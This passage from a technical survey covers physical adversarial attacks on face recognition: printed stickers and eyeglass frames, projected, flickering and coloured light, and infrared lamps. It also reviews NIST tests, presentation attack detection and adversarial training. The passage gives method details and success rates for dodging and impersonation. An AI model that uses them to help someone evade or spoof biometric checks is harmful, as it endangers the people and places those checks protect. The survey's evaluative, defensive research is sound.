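D predicts the colours of the pattern p after printing and photographing, and A bends and shifts the pattern as skin would. The mask M marks the area of the photograph x that the pattern then covers. B changes the position, brightness and contrast of the whole picture, and v is random noise. One condition c consists of a random draw of these steps and a choice of photograph.

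Expectation over transformations, a method that Athalye and colleagues published in 2018, looks for a pattern that works well on average across the conditions. For dodging, with r as a reference picture of the attacker, it solves

minimise over p: E[ s(x′(p, c), r) ] ≈ (1/n) Σᵢ s(x′(p, cᵢ), r),

where c₁ to cₙ are sampled conditions. For impersonation, r shows the victim and the attacker maximises the same average.

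A dodging pattern can have a good average score and still fail in some conditions. Suppose the similarity threshold is 0.30 and there are ten conditions. One pattern scores 0.25 in all ten, so the system never recognises the wearer. Another scores 0.10 in eight conditions and 0.70 in two. The method selects the second pattern because its average of 0.22 is lower, even though the system recognises the wearer in two conditions.

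The average score can also understate the risk of impersonation. A pattern that scores 0.10 against the victim in nine conditions and 0.60 in the tenth averages 0.15, yet it lets in an attacker who can keep trying. The highest score matters both to someone trying to pass a watchlist camera unrecognized, who needs it to stay below the threshold, and to an impersonator making repeated attempts at a door, who needs it to rise above the threshold.

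The result also depends on which conditions the attacker samples. Zheng and colleagues simulate changing light by adjusting the brightness and contrast of the whole picture, which leaves out shadows that move across the face. They also rotate the picture by at most 3 degrees in either direction.

They also changed how the optimisation weights the conditions as it runs. Condition i gets the weight 1 − Lᵢ/λ, where Lᵢ is the attack's loss in that condition, so conditions in which the pattern already works count most at first. As λ grows, the difficult conditions gain weight until all count about equally. In a simulation for one participant, this reached a better average than weighting all conditions equally from the start. The final objective is still an average, so it can still hide failures in individual conditions.

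### Eyeglass frames

In the best-known early trial, *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016), Sharif, Bhagavatula, Bauer and Reiter printed patterns on eyeglass frames. According to Wang and colleagues, the method penalised colours that a printer can't produce and abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels. The colour penalty is the product of a colour's distances from every printable colour, so it is zero for a printable colour and grows as the colour moves away from all of them.

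*A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives* (Sharif and colleagues, 2019) describes training a generative network to produce eyeglass frames, with a second network judging whether they resembled real ones. *Imperceptible Physical Attack against Face Recognition Systems via LED Illumination Modulation* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) cites a 100% success rate for the 2019 method on real faces against Face++, a commercial service.

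Zheng and colleagues point out that the eyeglass studies did not include changes of light or expression, and that the networks in those studies chose among at most 143 people. Modern recognisers compare embeddings instead and train on tens of thousands of people. The eyeglass method failed when Komkov and Petiushko tried it on such a network. Their own attack, AdvHat, used a printed sticker on a hat to lower the similarity that ArcFace computed between the wearer and the wearer's own picture. Zheng and colleagues used AdvHat as the comparison in their sticker study.

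### Stickers under different light and expressions

Zheng and colleagues used full access to an ArcFace network to design forehead stickers, then tested them against that network on ten people. Each person sat still half a metre from the camera, in a windowless room with a ring lamp in front of them. The camera moved on a rail, covering 5 degrees to either side and 2 degrees up and down. The trial included three light levels and four facial expressions (neutral, happy, sad and open-mouthed), and produced 5,880 pictures. AdvHat's original test also used ten people and three light levels, but produced only 128 pictures.

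In normal light with a neutral expression, the average similarity to the wearer's own reference picture fell from 0.92 without a sticker to 0.31 with one. AdvHat lowered it to 0.38. For impersonation, the average similarity to the victim rose from 0.09 to 0.30, compared with 0.24 for AdvHat.

Zheng and colleagues report similarities rather than success rates because a success rate depends on the threshold. The table shows how strongly, using each participant's average similarity to count how many of the ten would have succeeded at each of three example thresholds.

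| Threshold | Dodging | Impersonation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| 0.30 | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| 0.40 | 9 of 10 | 2 of 10 |

These counts use averages over many frames, so a participant who fails here might still have succeeded in some frames.

Three participants also tried dodging at each light level and with each expression. They wore one sticker designed for normal light and a neutral face, and another designed for varied light and expressions. Each entry gives the lowest and highest average similarity across the conditions.

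| Participant | What changed | No sticker | Sticker for one condition | Sticker for varied conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Light | 0.81–0.83 | 0.48–0.50 | 0.36–0.38 |
| 4 | Expression | 0.66–0.83 | 0.29–0.50 | 0.18–0.38 |
| 7 | Light | 0.92–0.96 | 0.38–0.44 | 0.29–0.38 |
| 7 | Expression | 0.91–0.95 | 0.40–0.45 | 0.34–0.38 |
| 9 | Light | 0.90–0.93 | 0.49–0.56 | 0.43–0.48 |
| 9 | Expression | 0.79–0.93 | 0.47–0.65 | 0.43–0.54 |

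The light level made little difference, but the test was easy because the lamp stayed in front of the face and only its strength changed, so no shadows moved. The trial did not test light from the side, which changes a face image far more. The head angles were also mild. At 5 degrees, a flat forehead patch keeps 99.6% of its width, while Georghiades and colleagues tested poses up to 24 degrees from the camera's axis.

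Expression mattered more, partly because it also changed similarity without a sticker. When participant 4 looked sad instead of neutral, similarity fell by 0.17 without a sticker and by 0.20 with the sticker designed for varied conditions. Most of the apparent improvement in the attack therefore came from the expression making the bare face harder to recognise. For participant 9, opening the mouth lowered similarity from 0.93 to 0.82 without a sticker, but weakened the attack with the sticker designed for one condition, raising similarity from 0.50 to 0.65.

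The sticker for varied conditions did better than the other sticker at every light level. Its average advantage was 0.07 in normal light, for which the other sticker was designed, and 0.07 and 0.10 at the other two levels. The gain was therefore mostly general, with little sign that the sticker had adapted specifically to different light.

Impersonation showed a similar pattern across light levels. With the sticker for varied conditions, the average similarities for three pairs of attacker and victim stayed between 0.37 and 0.42. Expression could still affect the result. When one attacker looked sad, the sticker for varied conditions raised the similarity to the victim from 0.18 to 0.31, while the sticker for one condition raised it only to 0.22.

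The trial compared each sticker with a bare forehead and with AdvHat, but not with a blank sticker, so it can't separate the effect of the pattern from the effect of covering part of the face. The impersonation results are better evidence that the pattern matters, since there is no obvious reason why a blank sticker would bring ten people closer to their chosen victims.

The stickers also worked less well on networks they were not designed for. Similarity to the victim rose by 0.08 to 0.12 on three other networks, compared with 0.21 on ArcFace. Zheng and colleagues call the current performance of physical attacks "far from satisfactory", even with a clearly visible sticker.

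### 3D patterns, face paint and phone screens

A flat sticker model can't predict which parts of a pattern disappear when the head turns. Later attacks therefore use a mesh, a surface of small connected triangles that represents the face in three dimensions. Wang and colleagues describe Face3DAdv, which applies a pattern to a generated 3D face and renders it from different viewpoints, and AT3D, which changes both the shape and the colouring of a facial mesh. With a mesh, expectation over transformations can average over turns of the head in three dimensions instead of rotations of a flat picture. The rendering still has to match the physical object and the way it sits on the skin.

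Only four studies in the survey, including AT3D, tested complete systems, such as phone unlocking and payment apps, outside a controlled setting. In 26 others, researchers photographed people in the laboratory and passed the pictures to a network or an online service.

*Adversarial Camouflage* (2026) tested face paint on 20 people of African, Caucasian, and South and East Asian origin. The researchers kept the lighting consistent and the picture quality high, which made the attack harder than with poor pictures. The paint worked relatively well against FaceNet-based networks and networks trained on synthetic faces. Across the networks, it moved the typical similarity of matching pictures significantly towards the threshold, but often not past it.

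Several participants also reported that Face ID, Apple's face recognition system, would not unlock their phones while they wore the paint. These reports suggest that the paint can affect a current commercial product, but they don't include a failure rate. A phone that stays locked has failed to recognise its owner, which isn't evidence that someone else could have unlocked it.

In *From Pixels to Reality* (2026), five volunteers held a phone displaying a pattern near the lower part of the face. The researchers prepared five patterns per person for each method they compared, and tested them on Face++, the small network MobileFaceNet and a commercial face recognition camera. In successful attacks, the system still found a face but could not confirm whose it was. The phone itself hides part of the face, so measuring the pattern's contribution requires a comparison with a blank screen.

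Some recognition systems use near-infrared cameras, which record light just outside the visible range. *Human-Imperceptible Physical Adversarial Attack for NIR Face Recognition Models* (2025) describes an attack on these systems. The attack optimises the shape and position of a pattern, because these carry over to the real world better than colours do. In physical dodging tests on four networks, the probability assigned to the correct person fell from 0.55–1.00 to 0.32–0.38. The attack kept working as the face moved, except when the pattern was extremely distorted or almost out of view.

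These probabilities don't show how often the attack succeeded. A network can give the correct person a probability of 0.38 and still rank them first if it divides the rest among many others. In the impersonation tests, the correct person's probability fell to between 0.23 and 0.33, but the intended victim may or may not have ranked first.

### Light as the attack

Light can alter a face without any printed object, as in the physical replay of adversarial relighting. In another attack, described in *Adversarial Light Projection Attacks on Face Recognition Systems*, Nguyen, Arora and colleagues (2020) projected visible patterns onto faces. Fang and colleagues used a flickering lamp. In *Rethinking the Threat and Accessibility of Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems*, Cao, Zhu and colleagues (2024) lit printed portraits with coloured light in an attack called AdvColor.

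| Trial | In front of the camera | Room light | Pose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projection (Nguyen and colleagues) | 50 live people | Fixed | Small natural head movements |
| Flickering lamp (Fang and colleagues) | 3 live people | Other light added in an informal check | No head turns |
| Coloured light (Cao and colleagues) | Printed portraits | Several lamp angles and distances | Several camera angles |

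Steady light in the room weakens projected and flickering patterns in the same way. Suppose the room light gives a patch of skin brightness a, and the attacker's light adds between 0 and m. The contrast of the pattern, which is the difference between its brightest and darkest values divided by their sum, is

m / (2a + m).

The contrast is 100% in an otherwise dark room. It falls to 33% when the room light is as strong as the attacker's, and to 9% when the room light is five times as strong.

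### Projected patterns and infrared light

A projector can light one patch of skin and leave the patch next to it dark, so it can produce off-subspace perturbations that no distant lamp could. But projecting light is more limited than editing the image file, because a projector can only add light, and dark skin reflects less of that light than pale skin does.

Nguyen and colleagues attacked FaceNet and SphereFace as white-box targets, and a commercial system using patterns computed on FaceNet. Each participant made small head movements for about 30 seconds while a camera recorded the projected pattern on their face. The threshold corresponded to a false match rate of one in 10,000. The entries below give the number of successful attempts.

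| Aim | FaceNet | SphereFace | Commercial system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonate one fixed celebrity | 23 of 25 | 21 of 25 | 15 of 25 |
| Impersonate one of three celebrities | 14 of 15 | 12 of 15 | – |
| Impersonate each of five similar-looking people | 44 of 50 | 39 of 50 | – |
| Dodge | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

An impersonation attempt counted as successful if a single frame passed the threshold, which is a lenient rule. If a recording has 300 frames and each has an independent 1% chance of passing, at least one passes 95% of the time. Ordinary false matches still can't explain the results, because at a rate of one in 10,000, an impostor with 300 independent frames would pass only about 3% of the time. The projected pattern clearly helped, but the results don't show how reliable it was from one frame to the next.

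A dodging attempt should count as successful only if every frame fails to match, because one matching frame is enough for a watchlist camera to recognise someone. Nguyen and colleagues describe no separate rule for dodging. They also didn't test the same people under plain projected light, and that light alone could have lowered some scores.

The success rates are uncertain because the samples are small. For example, 15 successes in 25 attempts on the commercial system are compatible with a true rate from about 41% to 77%. Choosing similar-looking victims did not visibly raise the success rate, although an attacker might expect a smaller score margin with a look-alike. On FaceNet, the rate was 88% for those victims and 92% for the fixed celebrity.

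To save computing time, Nguyen and colleagues averaged many altered pictures and computed one score for the result, whereas expectation over transformations scores each picture and averages the scores. Averaging shifted and rotated faces produces a blurred face, and a pattern tuned to it may fail on each of the sharp pictures, so they also optimised the pattern for the original photograph.

Nguyen and colleagues observed that attempts failed when strong room light or directional light overpowered the projection, or when the participant turned their head too far. They didn't measure how strong the light or how large the turn had to be to cause a failure, and they didn't test other thresholds.

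Unlike a projector's light, infrared light is invisible to people. In 2018 Zhou and colleagues attacked FaceNet with small infrared lamps on a cap, and Fang and colleagues cite a success rate above 77% for this attack on real faces. They cite a rate above 85% for a 2019 visible-light attack by Shen and colleagues, which alternates a pattern with a second picture so quickly that people see them blend together. The rates come from separate trials, so they don't establish which kind of light works better. A filter that blocks infrared light is a simple countermeasure, and many cameras contain one.

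Some 3D recognition systems measure the shape of a face by projecting a known pattern of light and recording how it bends. An attacker can make the system reconstruct the wrong shape by interfering with the pattern or adding more light. *Face De-Identification* describes an attack that combines both methods and tolerates head movement. Because the attack targets the shape measurement, a network that handles ordinary photographs well could still receive a false 3D face.

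### Flickering lamps

Many cameras read an image one row at a time. If a lamp flickers faster than people can perceive, some rows record the face while the lamp is on and others while it is off, and the picture gets stripes. Fang and colleagues express this as

x′ᵢⱼ = rᵢ xᵢⱼ,

where xᵢⱼ is the pixel in row i and column j under steady light, and rᵢ depends on how much light arrived while the camera was recording that row. Each row is brighter or darker as a whole. The attacker doesn't need to know whose face it is and can use the same stripes for everybody.

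With wide stripes, two of three face detectors found no face in any picture. The third missed 98% of faces at the shortest distance and 93% at the longest.

With narrow stripes, the detectors still worked, but the recognisers made false matches. Fang and colleagues photographed two different people under the same flickering lamp and counted a success if the recogniser matched them as the same person. This is closer to impersonation, though they call it dodging. At the best settings, the success rate was 100% for Dlib, FaceNet and ArcFace. With finer stripes, the rate for ArcFace fell to 69%.

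This test assumes that the attacker controls the lamp both when the victim enrols and during the attack. Both pictures then contain the same stripes, which may account for much of their similarity. The result therefore doesn't show that an attacker could match a victim who enrolled in ordinary light. The effective sample is also much smaller than the number of pictures, because three volunteers form only three pairs of different people.

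Fang and colleagues repeated the attack with daylight from windows and ordinary lamps, and report that it still worked, but give no rates or light levels. In some detection tests they tilted the camera, which changed the angle of the stripes. Tilting the camera is not equivalent to turning the head, because a tilted camera still records both sides of the face.

### Coloured light on printed portraits

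Unlike the other attacks, AdvColor targets the liveness check, a program meant to distinguish a live face from a photograph, mask or screen. Cao and colleagues hold up a printed portrait of the victim, which already resembles the person the system is checking for, and search for a colour of light that makes the liveness check accept the print. The search also uses expectation over transformations, averaging over simulated glare, brightness, blur and rotation.

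The main target was CDCN++, a published liveness network. In ordinary light, it wrongly accepted 7% of the printed portraits. Under the most effective coloured lighting for the attack, it accepted 96%, and 88% of the portraits passed the whole process, which also included a picture-quality check and the face comparison.

A lamp almost directly in front of the print caused glare, and a lamp to the side worked better. Placing the lamp too close also caused glare, while placing it too far away made the picture dark. Cao and colleagues then tested three colours that had worked on many portraits, taking 100 photographs of each in two arrangements. The table gives the percentage that passed the whole process.

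| Colour | Lamp 30° to the side, camera in front | Camera 30° to the side, lamp in front |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87 | 42 |
| 2 | 64 | 35 |
| 3 | 52 | 24 |

Success fell by roughly half when the camera viewed the print at an angle. Cao and colleagues attribute the drop to the angle distorting the face, but the lamp had also moved between the two arrangements, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of camera angle.

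The results for light direction don't carry over to live faces. A flat print has the same surface normal everywhere, so in the Lambertian model a distant lamp brightens or darkens all of it by the same factor. The shadows in the original portrait stay where they were, whereas on a real face the same lamp would create new shadows and remove others.

Two commercial liveness checks were much harder to fool. Cao and colleagues submitted 500 photographs with randomly chosen colours, angles and distances, and the checks accepted 10.6% and 3.2% of them. One reason is that commercial systems often require the area around the face to be visible, which reveals the edges of the paper. One of the two was also very sensitive to the light at the scene and often rejected pictures taken in coloured light. These rates may understate the threat from a determined attacker, because the researchers had too little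 access to optimise the colours for either system. The rates also include any prints that the systems would have accepted in ordinary light.

### Distance, cooperation and missing liveness checks

The people in these trials knew where the camera was and tried to help the attack succeed. These conditions are realistic for impersonation at a door, where the attacker can stand still, look straight ahead and try again. They are much less realistic for dodging a watchlist camera, where a person walks through changing light and may not know when the camera is recording.

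Distance matters for the same reason. The camera was half a metre away in the sticker trial and less than 30 centimetres away in the lamp trial. At five metres, the same camera would record a sticker at a tenth of the width it has at half a metre, using a hundredth as many pixels. Fine details that the attack relies on could disappear before alignment begins.

Some recent trials still use old networks. *Ghost Attack* (2026), which adapts a nineteenth-century optical illusion, includes a physical test on VGG-Face, a network from 2015. Tests on such an old network can show that a method is able to work, but they are a poor guide to how often it would work on a system installed today.

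A bright sticker or coloured lamp would attract attention at a staffed border gate but perhaps not at an unattended door. Cao and colleagues surveyed 40 people who work in the industry and found that 78% considered attacks with visible changes more harmful in practice than attacks with tightly limited pixel changes, and 98% considered the visible attacks easier to carry out.

Zheng et al., Nguyen et al. and Fang et al. all passed their pictures to recognition networks without a liveness check. Adding one might not stop these attacks. A check designed to reject photographs and masks might accept a live person wearing a sticker, or it might react to the printed surface. Nguyen et al. suspect that checks built for static fakes would be inadequate against projected light, but they did not test any.

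## Official tests and records of deployed systems

The trials of worn patterns and projected light involved a few dozen people at most, while NIST tests commercial algorithms on millions of photographs. Developers send NIST compiled software, which it runs on pictures the developers have never seen. Its Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (FRTE) measures how well the software recognises people. Separate tests cover picture quality, fakes shown to a camera, and morphs, which blend photographs of two people. Patrick Grother of NIST (2026) lists these tests in a talk called *Face Recognition: A Solved Problem?*, and none of them specifically measures how well a recogniser withstands adversarial examples.

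### Recognition without an attacker

The best algorithms rarely fail on good frontal pictures. In February 2023, software from the French company Idemia reached 99.88% accuracy in a mugshot test with 12 million faces, according to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test*. IDEMIA Public Security (2026) says it came first in most search tests in August 2026, including all the mugshot tests. It also reports over 40% fewer errors on border photographs than its 2025 entry made.

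Lower-ranked algorithms also have low error rates. In March 2026 an algorithm from Iris ID ranked 112th of more than 350 at matching pairs of border photographs. It missed 1.08% of true matches at a false match rate of one in a million, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*.

Grother illustrates the improvement over time with two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. Algorithms from 2024 and 2025 gave the pair a score that fewer than one in two million pairs of different people would reach. One in 500 such pairs would reach the score from a 2014 NEC algorithm. To match the photographs with a Cogent algorithm from the same year, an operator would have had to accept 48% of pairs of different people. A single pair can't measure average progress, but Grother also describes the gains in NIST's tests as broad and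 durable. He warns against keeping old algorithms in service, so the latest results may overstate the accuracy of a system installed years ago.

A low false non-match rate in FRTE is weak evidence that a system resists dodging. The rate measures the share of same-person comparisons that score below the threshold, but not how far above it the others score. Two systems with equally low rates may therefore differ greatly in how far an attack has to lower a score to prevent a match.

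### Border, kiosk and profile pictures

Two of NIST's search tests use the same gallery of portraits, which closely follow the ISO standard for identity photographs. The probes are photographs from an airport immigration lane in one test and from a registered-traveller kiosk in the other (NIST, 2021). ROC (2025), a vendor, describes the kiosk photographs as lower in quality or off-angle.

Accuracy in one-to-one comparisons depends heavily on capture conditions. According to the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Face Recognition Technology Accuracy and Performance*, 233 of 503 algorithms were more than 99% accurate when comparing carefully posed photographs with visa photographs. None reached 99% when comparing unposed photographs, in which the face may be turned, tilted or partly hidden, with kiosk photographs. The false match rates were one in a million or one in 100,000.

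This gap doesn't show how much of the loss comes from pose and how much from light, because the camera, framing, resolution and traveller's behaviour change along with both. NIST did not set out to separate these effects, and *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2018) does not cover the causes of recognition failures.

Head angle is easier to isolate than light. NIST's 2019 search test, reported in *Face Recognition Vendor Test*, included both frontal and profile mugshots. Police often take both in one session, with the same camera and lamps, so the main difference is the turn of the head. The one-to-one tests also have a category for visa and border pictures with a sideways turn (yaw) of at least 45 degrees. Biometric Update's *Entrust face biometrics show major gains in NIST FRTE* lists categories for January 2026, but none for side light or shadow.

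Entrust's algorithm ranked 178th on ordinary visa and border pictures and 181st in the category for large yaw (heads turned far to the side). These similar ranks don't show that it was equally accurate on both, because the ranks would stay the same even if every algorithm made ten times as many errors on turned heads.

In his 2026 talk, Grother gives an example using pictures of himself. He enrolled a 2004 portrait in a gallery with 12 million other people, then searched for it using other pictures and ten algorithms. Searches using pictures with 90 degrees of yaw, with 55 degrees of upward or downward tilt (pitch), and in shadow all returned the portrait first, with a high score. But one other picture did not return the portrait among the first 50 candidates, and another succeeded with only one algorithm, which ranked the portrait 15th. These results cover only one man's photographs, so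 they can't give an error rate.

Grother's charts also show both the false non-match rate and the false match rate rising with yaw at a fixed threshold. The rise in false matches matters for impersonation because turning the head can bring some strangers closer to a match. Very small pictures have a similar effect. In one of his examples, a 32-by-24-pixel face picture scored high against a different person. He advises operators to keep such unusual inputs away from the network.

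NIST runs these tests on stored pictures, whereas the testing company BixeLab evaluated an algorithm from the vendor Cognitec on operational data from Brisbane airport in late 2025 and early 2026. Biometric Update's *BixeLab testing activity highlights expansion of biometric assurance* reports that one part of the evaluation searched pictures from bag-drop machines against a gallery of 7,712 references. With a gallery of that size, a false match rate of about one in 770,000 keeps the chance of a false alarm per search near 1%, if comparisons are independent. A gallery of 12 million would need a rate near one in 1.2 billion for the same chance. An airport can therefore set a much lower threshold than a national mugshot search, so an impersonator needs a lower similarity score to be matched.

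### Rules for head angle and light

Grother uses the term "capture envelope" for the conditions in which recognition should work. His example allows 5 degrees of yaw, 5 degrees of pitch and 8 degrees of sideways tilt (roll) in either direction. Systems that can take another picture use automatic quality checks to keep people within such limits. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric sample quality* (2025) specifies how to compute quality measures from one image. It covers head-pose estimation, brightness and brightness histograms, which count the pixels at each brightness level. It doesn't cover the evaluation of recognition algorithms.

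NIST (2022) lists the amount and evenness of light as imaging variables that affect accuracy, and head orientation as a variable that depends on the person. *Why measure quality* (Grother, 2021) notes that system design problems are typically systematic and persistent. A badly placed lamp, for example, affects everyone who uses a gate, while head angle varies from person to person. An attacker can also prepare for a fixed lamp because its light is predictable.

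NIST's image-defect test checks whether software measures such properties correctly, for example by comparing estimated head angles with angles that people determined by hand. Yang (2023) describes 20 measures, including pose but not neutral expression, which affected the sticker attacks more than lamp strength did. NIST found that pitch, yaw and roll were among the measures developers implemented most often. A 2025 NIST talk matches the components of OFIQ, an open-source program for face image quality, to algorithms in the test. Its list includes overexposure, underexposure and head pose, but not uneven light across the face.

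Gentric (2021), of Idemia, used limits chosen to reject few existing identity documents and found that people at a live camera break them far more often than people in document photographs.

| | Roll | Pitch | Yaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit | 8° | 15° | 10.3° |
| Live pictures beyond the limit | 3.7% | 2.7% | 6.2% |
| Document photographs beyond the limit | 0.17% | 0.13% | 0.10% |

Gentric distinguishes good rejections, where the picture would have failed to match, from bad ones, where it would have matched. A tighter limit causes more bad rejections, and the traveller must try again after each one.

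A limit on head angle stops an attacker from using the turned poses in which the system makes more errors, but it also makes a worn pattern easier to design because the pattern has to work in fewer poses. A patch of cheek that slants 45 degrees away from the camera keeps 91% of its apparent width when the head turns a further 5 degrees, but only 37% after a 30-degree turn. Zheng and colleagues' forehead stickers worked when the camera moved 5 degrees to either side, the same range of yaw that Grother's envelope allows.

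Rules about light have similar gaps. Suppose each cheek slants 45 degrees away from the camera, one to the left and one to the right. In the Lambertian model, a lamp 30 degrees to one side lights the nearer cheek at cos 15°, or 97% of full strength, and the other at cos 75°, or 26%. A check that compares the cheeks' brightness would reject this image. But it would accept an image lit from directly below, because both cheeks receive equal light, even though Zhang and colleagues found light from below especially harmful in their simulations. It would also be unlikely to detect a pixel perturbation of 8/255, which would hardly change the comparison.

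A watchlist camera usually can't get a second picture of a passer-by, so the system has to search with whatever pose and light it captured or skip the search.

### Detecting fakes in front of the camera

Even a perfect face recogniser can accept a photograph of the victim held up to the camera, because the photograph shows the victim's face. Presentation attack detection (PAD) checks that a live, undisguised face is in front of the camera. It covers physical attempts to impersonate someone or to evade recognition (dodging).

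A PAD algorithm gives each picture a score, and the system flags the picture as an attack if the score reaches a threshold T. The standard ISO/IEC 30107-3 defines two error rates. The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is the share of attacks that the system accepts as genuine. The bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) is the share of genuine pictures that it flags as attacks:

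APCER(T) = attacks scoring below T / all attacks

BPCER(T) = genuine pictures scoring T or more / all genuine pictures.

Raising T lets more attacks through and stops fewer honest users. If one in 10,000 travellers at a gate is an attacker, a BPCER of 1% stops about 100 honest travellers for every attacker who arrives. A bank worried about fraud may accept that ratio, but an airport may not.

In *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10*, Ngan, Grother and Hom (2023) tested 82 algorithms from 45 developers on about 20,000 attacks and 21,000 genuine presentations, mostly still pictures. All 82 algorithms check for impersonation, and 27 also check for evasion. The table gives the best result for each type of attack, in per cent, and these results come from different algorithms. "Missed" is the APCER when the BPCER is 1%, and "False alarms" is the BPCER when the APCER is 1%.

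| Attack | Impersonation: missed | Impersonation: false alarms | Evasion: missed | Evasion: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flexible silicone mask | 0 | 0.03 | 5 | 1.4 |
| Protective face mask | – | – | 0 | 0 |
| Photograph on paper or a screen | 0 | 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| The same photograph, edges hidden | 0.5 | 0.6 | 6 | 5.2 |
| Undisclosed type 1 | 7 | 6.9 | 13 | 15.1 |
| Undisclosed type 2 | – | – | 12 | 3.5 |
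| Undisclosed type 4 | 13 | 20.0 | 62 | 19.1 |
| Undisclosed type 5 | – | – | 0 | 0.05 |
| Undisclosed type 7 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 14 | 3.5 |
| Undisclosed type 9 | – | – | 5.2 | 2.8 |

No single product achieved all these results. The evasion detector that caught every attack of type 5 missed 57% of silicone masks and 82% of type 4 attacks. An attacker can choose the attack type that a product handles worst, so the lowest figures in the table overstate the security of any one system.

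The threshold can matter as much as the algorithm. Cyberlink's evasion detector missed 52% of type 7 attacks at a BPCER of 1%, but only 1% of them when NIST allowed a BPCER of 3.5%.

Hiding the edges of the photograph and the hands holding it increased every algorithm's error rates. Some detectors probably relied more on these surroundings than on the face. The silicone-mask test used 207 pictures, so even if they were independent, an algorithm that missed none could still have a true miss rate of up to about 1.4%.

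Ngan and colleagues found that many algorithms made fewer errors on video than on a still picture from the same session. Adding the scores of four of the more accurate algorithms worked better than using the best single algorithm in every impersonation category and most evasion categories.

It is unknown whether these attacks included adversarial patterns or unusual lighting. Ngan and colleagues name only the photographs, silicone masks and protective masks. Some of the protective masks had printed patterns, but the report does not describe these as designed to fool a recogniser. All the attacks, including the six undisclosed types, had been described publicly before the test. By then, researchers had published attacks using adversarial eyeglass frames and infrared lamps on caps, so NIST could have included either.

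Even if it did, the test would show only whether a detector flags such an object, not whether a recogniser resists it. The test also can't show how light and pose affect detection, because a fixed colour camera recorded cooperative people with neutral expressions near the centre of the frame, and the report doesn't break down its results by head angle or light. The report leaves out systems that use infrared light, measure depth, flash coloured lights or ask the user to move.

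### Attacks on deployed systems

Reports of fooled face recognition often mix different kinds of attack. A printed photograph, a mask of the victim and a face-swap video all show the victim's features to the recogniser, so a match is correct for the image even though the victim is not present. In a physical adversarial attack in the strict sense, the camera records the attacker's own face, and a computed pattern or light on it causes the network to misidentify it.

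A morph falls between these cases, because it resembles both people whose photographs it blends. If a passport office accepts a morph from an applicant, the applicant and an accomplice may both be able to travel on the passport. NIST's *FATE MORPH* page, updated in January 2026, reports the share of morphs that each detector misses when set to wrongly flag 0.3% of genuine photographs. Grother noted in a 2026 talk that detectors working from a single picture don't generalise to unfamiliar ways of making morphs. Detectors that compare the suspect picture with a live one generalise better.

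In an injection attack, the attacker bypasses the camera and feeds any image or video directly into the software, for example through a virtual camera on a phone. The input might be a face-swap video or a photograph with a pixel perturbation. An injected perturbation would not be degraded by printing, lighting or the camera lens, so injection could turn a digital laboratory attack into an attack on a remote identity check.

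NIST's PAD test excludes injection attacks, but the European specification CEN/TS 18099 covers them. ID Tech Wire (2026) reports that a product from the vendor Aware blocked all 600 injection attempts in a BixeLab test, which used ten kinds of fake and four methods of attack. If the attempts were independent, this result would still be compatible with a true attack success rate of up to 0.5%. An attacker who adapts to the product could succeed more often.

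Deployed systems provide much less data. By early 2020 the US border system had caught 252 people using documents fraudulently, including 75 who held genuine US papers that had been stolen, according to Biometric Update's *NIST rolls up its sleeves to test facial recognition*. These people had presented someone else's papers, which requires no change to the face or the light. The figure also excludes anyone the system missed. Border official John Wagner told Congress that he knew of no false matches but wouldn't rule out a "handful".

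Some false matches do become public. Grother's 2026 talk includes the cases of Robert Williams and Nijeer Parks, whom US police arrested after face recognition matched them to pictures of other people. Nobody had attacked the software in either case. The errors came to light because the innocent men contested them, which a successful impersonator has no reason to do.

None of these records contains a confirmed adversarial example in the strict sense. They don't come from a systematic survey of court files and news archives, so they can't rule out that such an attack has happened. Even a thorough search could miss one, because a successful impersonation appears in the log as an ordinary match, and a person who evades a watchlist looks like anyone who isn't on it. To identify the cause, an investigator would need the stored picture and a reason to examine it, and the operator would then have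 to publish the finding.

Attackers may also have had little need for adversarial examples so far. Someone who can pass with a stolen passport or a video of the victim gains nothing by computing an adversarial pattern for a pair of glasses, even if the recogniser is vulnerable to it.

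## Tests of defences

Public records of deployed systems contain little information about adversarial examples, so most evidence about defences comes from laboratory tests. A result against an adaptive attack is much stronger evidence than a result against a fixed set of attacked images.

### Adversarial training

In adversarial training, the developer attacks the network throughout its training and teaches it to answer correctly anyway. For face embeddings, Yang and colleagues write the objective as

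minimise over ω and W: (1/n) Σᵢ max over ‖δᵢ‖∞ ≤ ε of L( f(xᵢ + δᵢ), yᵢ, W ).

Here f is the embedding network with weights ω, and yᵢ is the identity of the person in training photograph xᵢ. The matrix W holds one list of weights for each training identity, and the loss L is small when the network assigns the photograph to the right person. The inner maximization finds the most harmful perturbation within the limit, and the outer minimization adjusts the network to withstand it. After training, the system uses only f to compare people who were not in the training set, so the robustness has to carry over to new faces.

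Yang and colleagues used nine PGD steps per picture with a limit of 8/255, so each round of training takes about ten times as much computation as usual. They compared the result with TRADES, a variant that balances ordinary accuracy against robustness, and with three filters that need no retraining. The table gives the median size of the smallest perturbation that caused an error, in brightness levels out of 255. The "pixel limit" columns give the largest change to any pixel, and the last column gives the root-mean-square change over the picture. The undefended network is an IResNet50 trained with the Softmax loss, and they probably added the filters to this same network.

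| Defence | Accuracy without attack (%) | Dodging, pixel limit | Impersonation, pixel limit | Dodging, root-mean-square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.6 | 1.66 | 1.41 | 0.78 |
| JPEG compression | 99.6 | 2.77 | 2.23 | 0.75 |
| Fewer brightness levels | 99.6 | 2.00 | 1.12 | 0.78 |
| Random resizing and padding | 99.4 | 4.56 | 4.77 | 1.86 |
| PGD training | 91.3 | 10.34 | 10.23 | 2.06 |
| TRADES | 91.0 | 10.59 | 10.30 | 2.38 |

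An ordinary white-box attack is already adaptive against adversarial training, because the defence consists of the network's own weights. Adversarial training improved robustness, but half the pairs still failed at a perturbation size of around 10/255. PGD training did not include the attack that minimises the perturbation's overall length, and against that attack it raised the necessary size only 2.6-fold.

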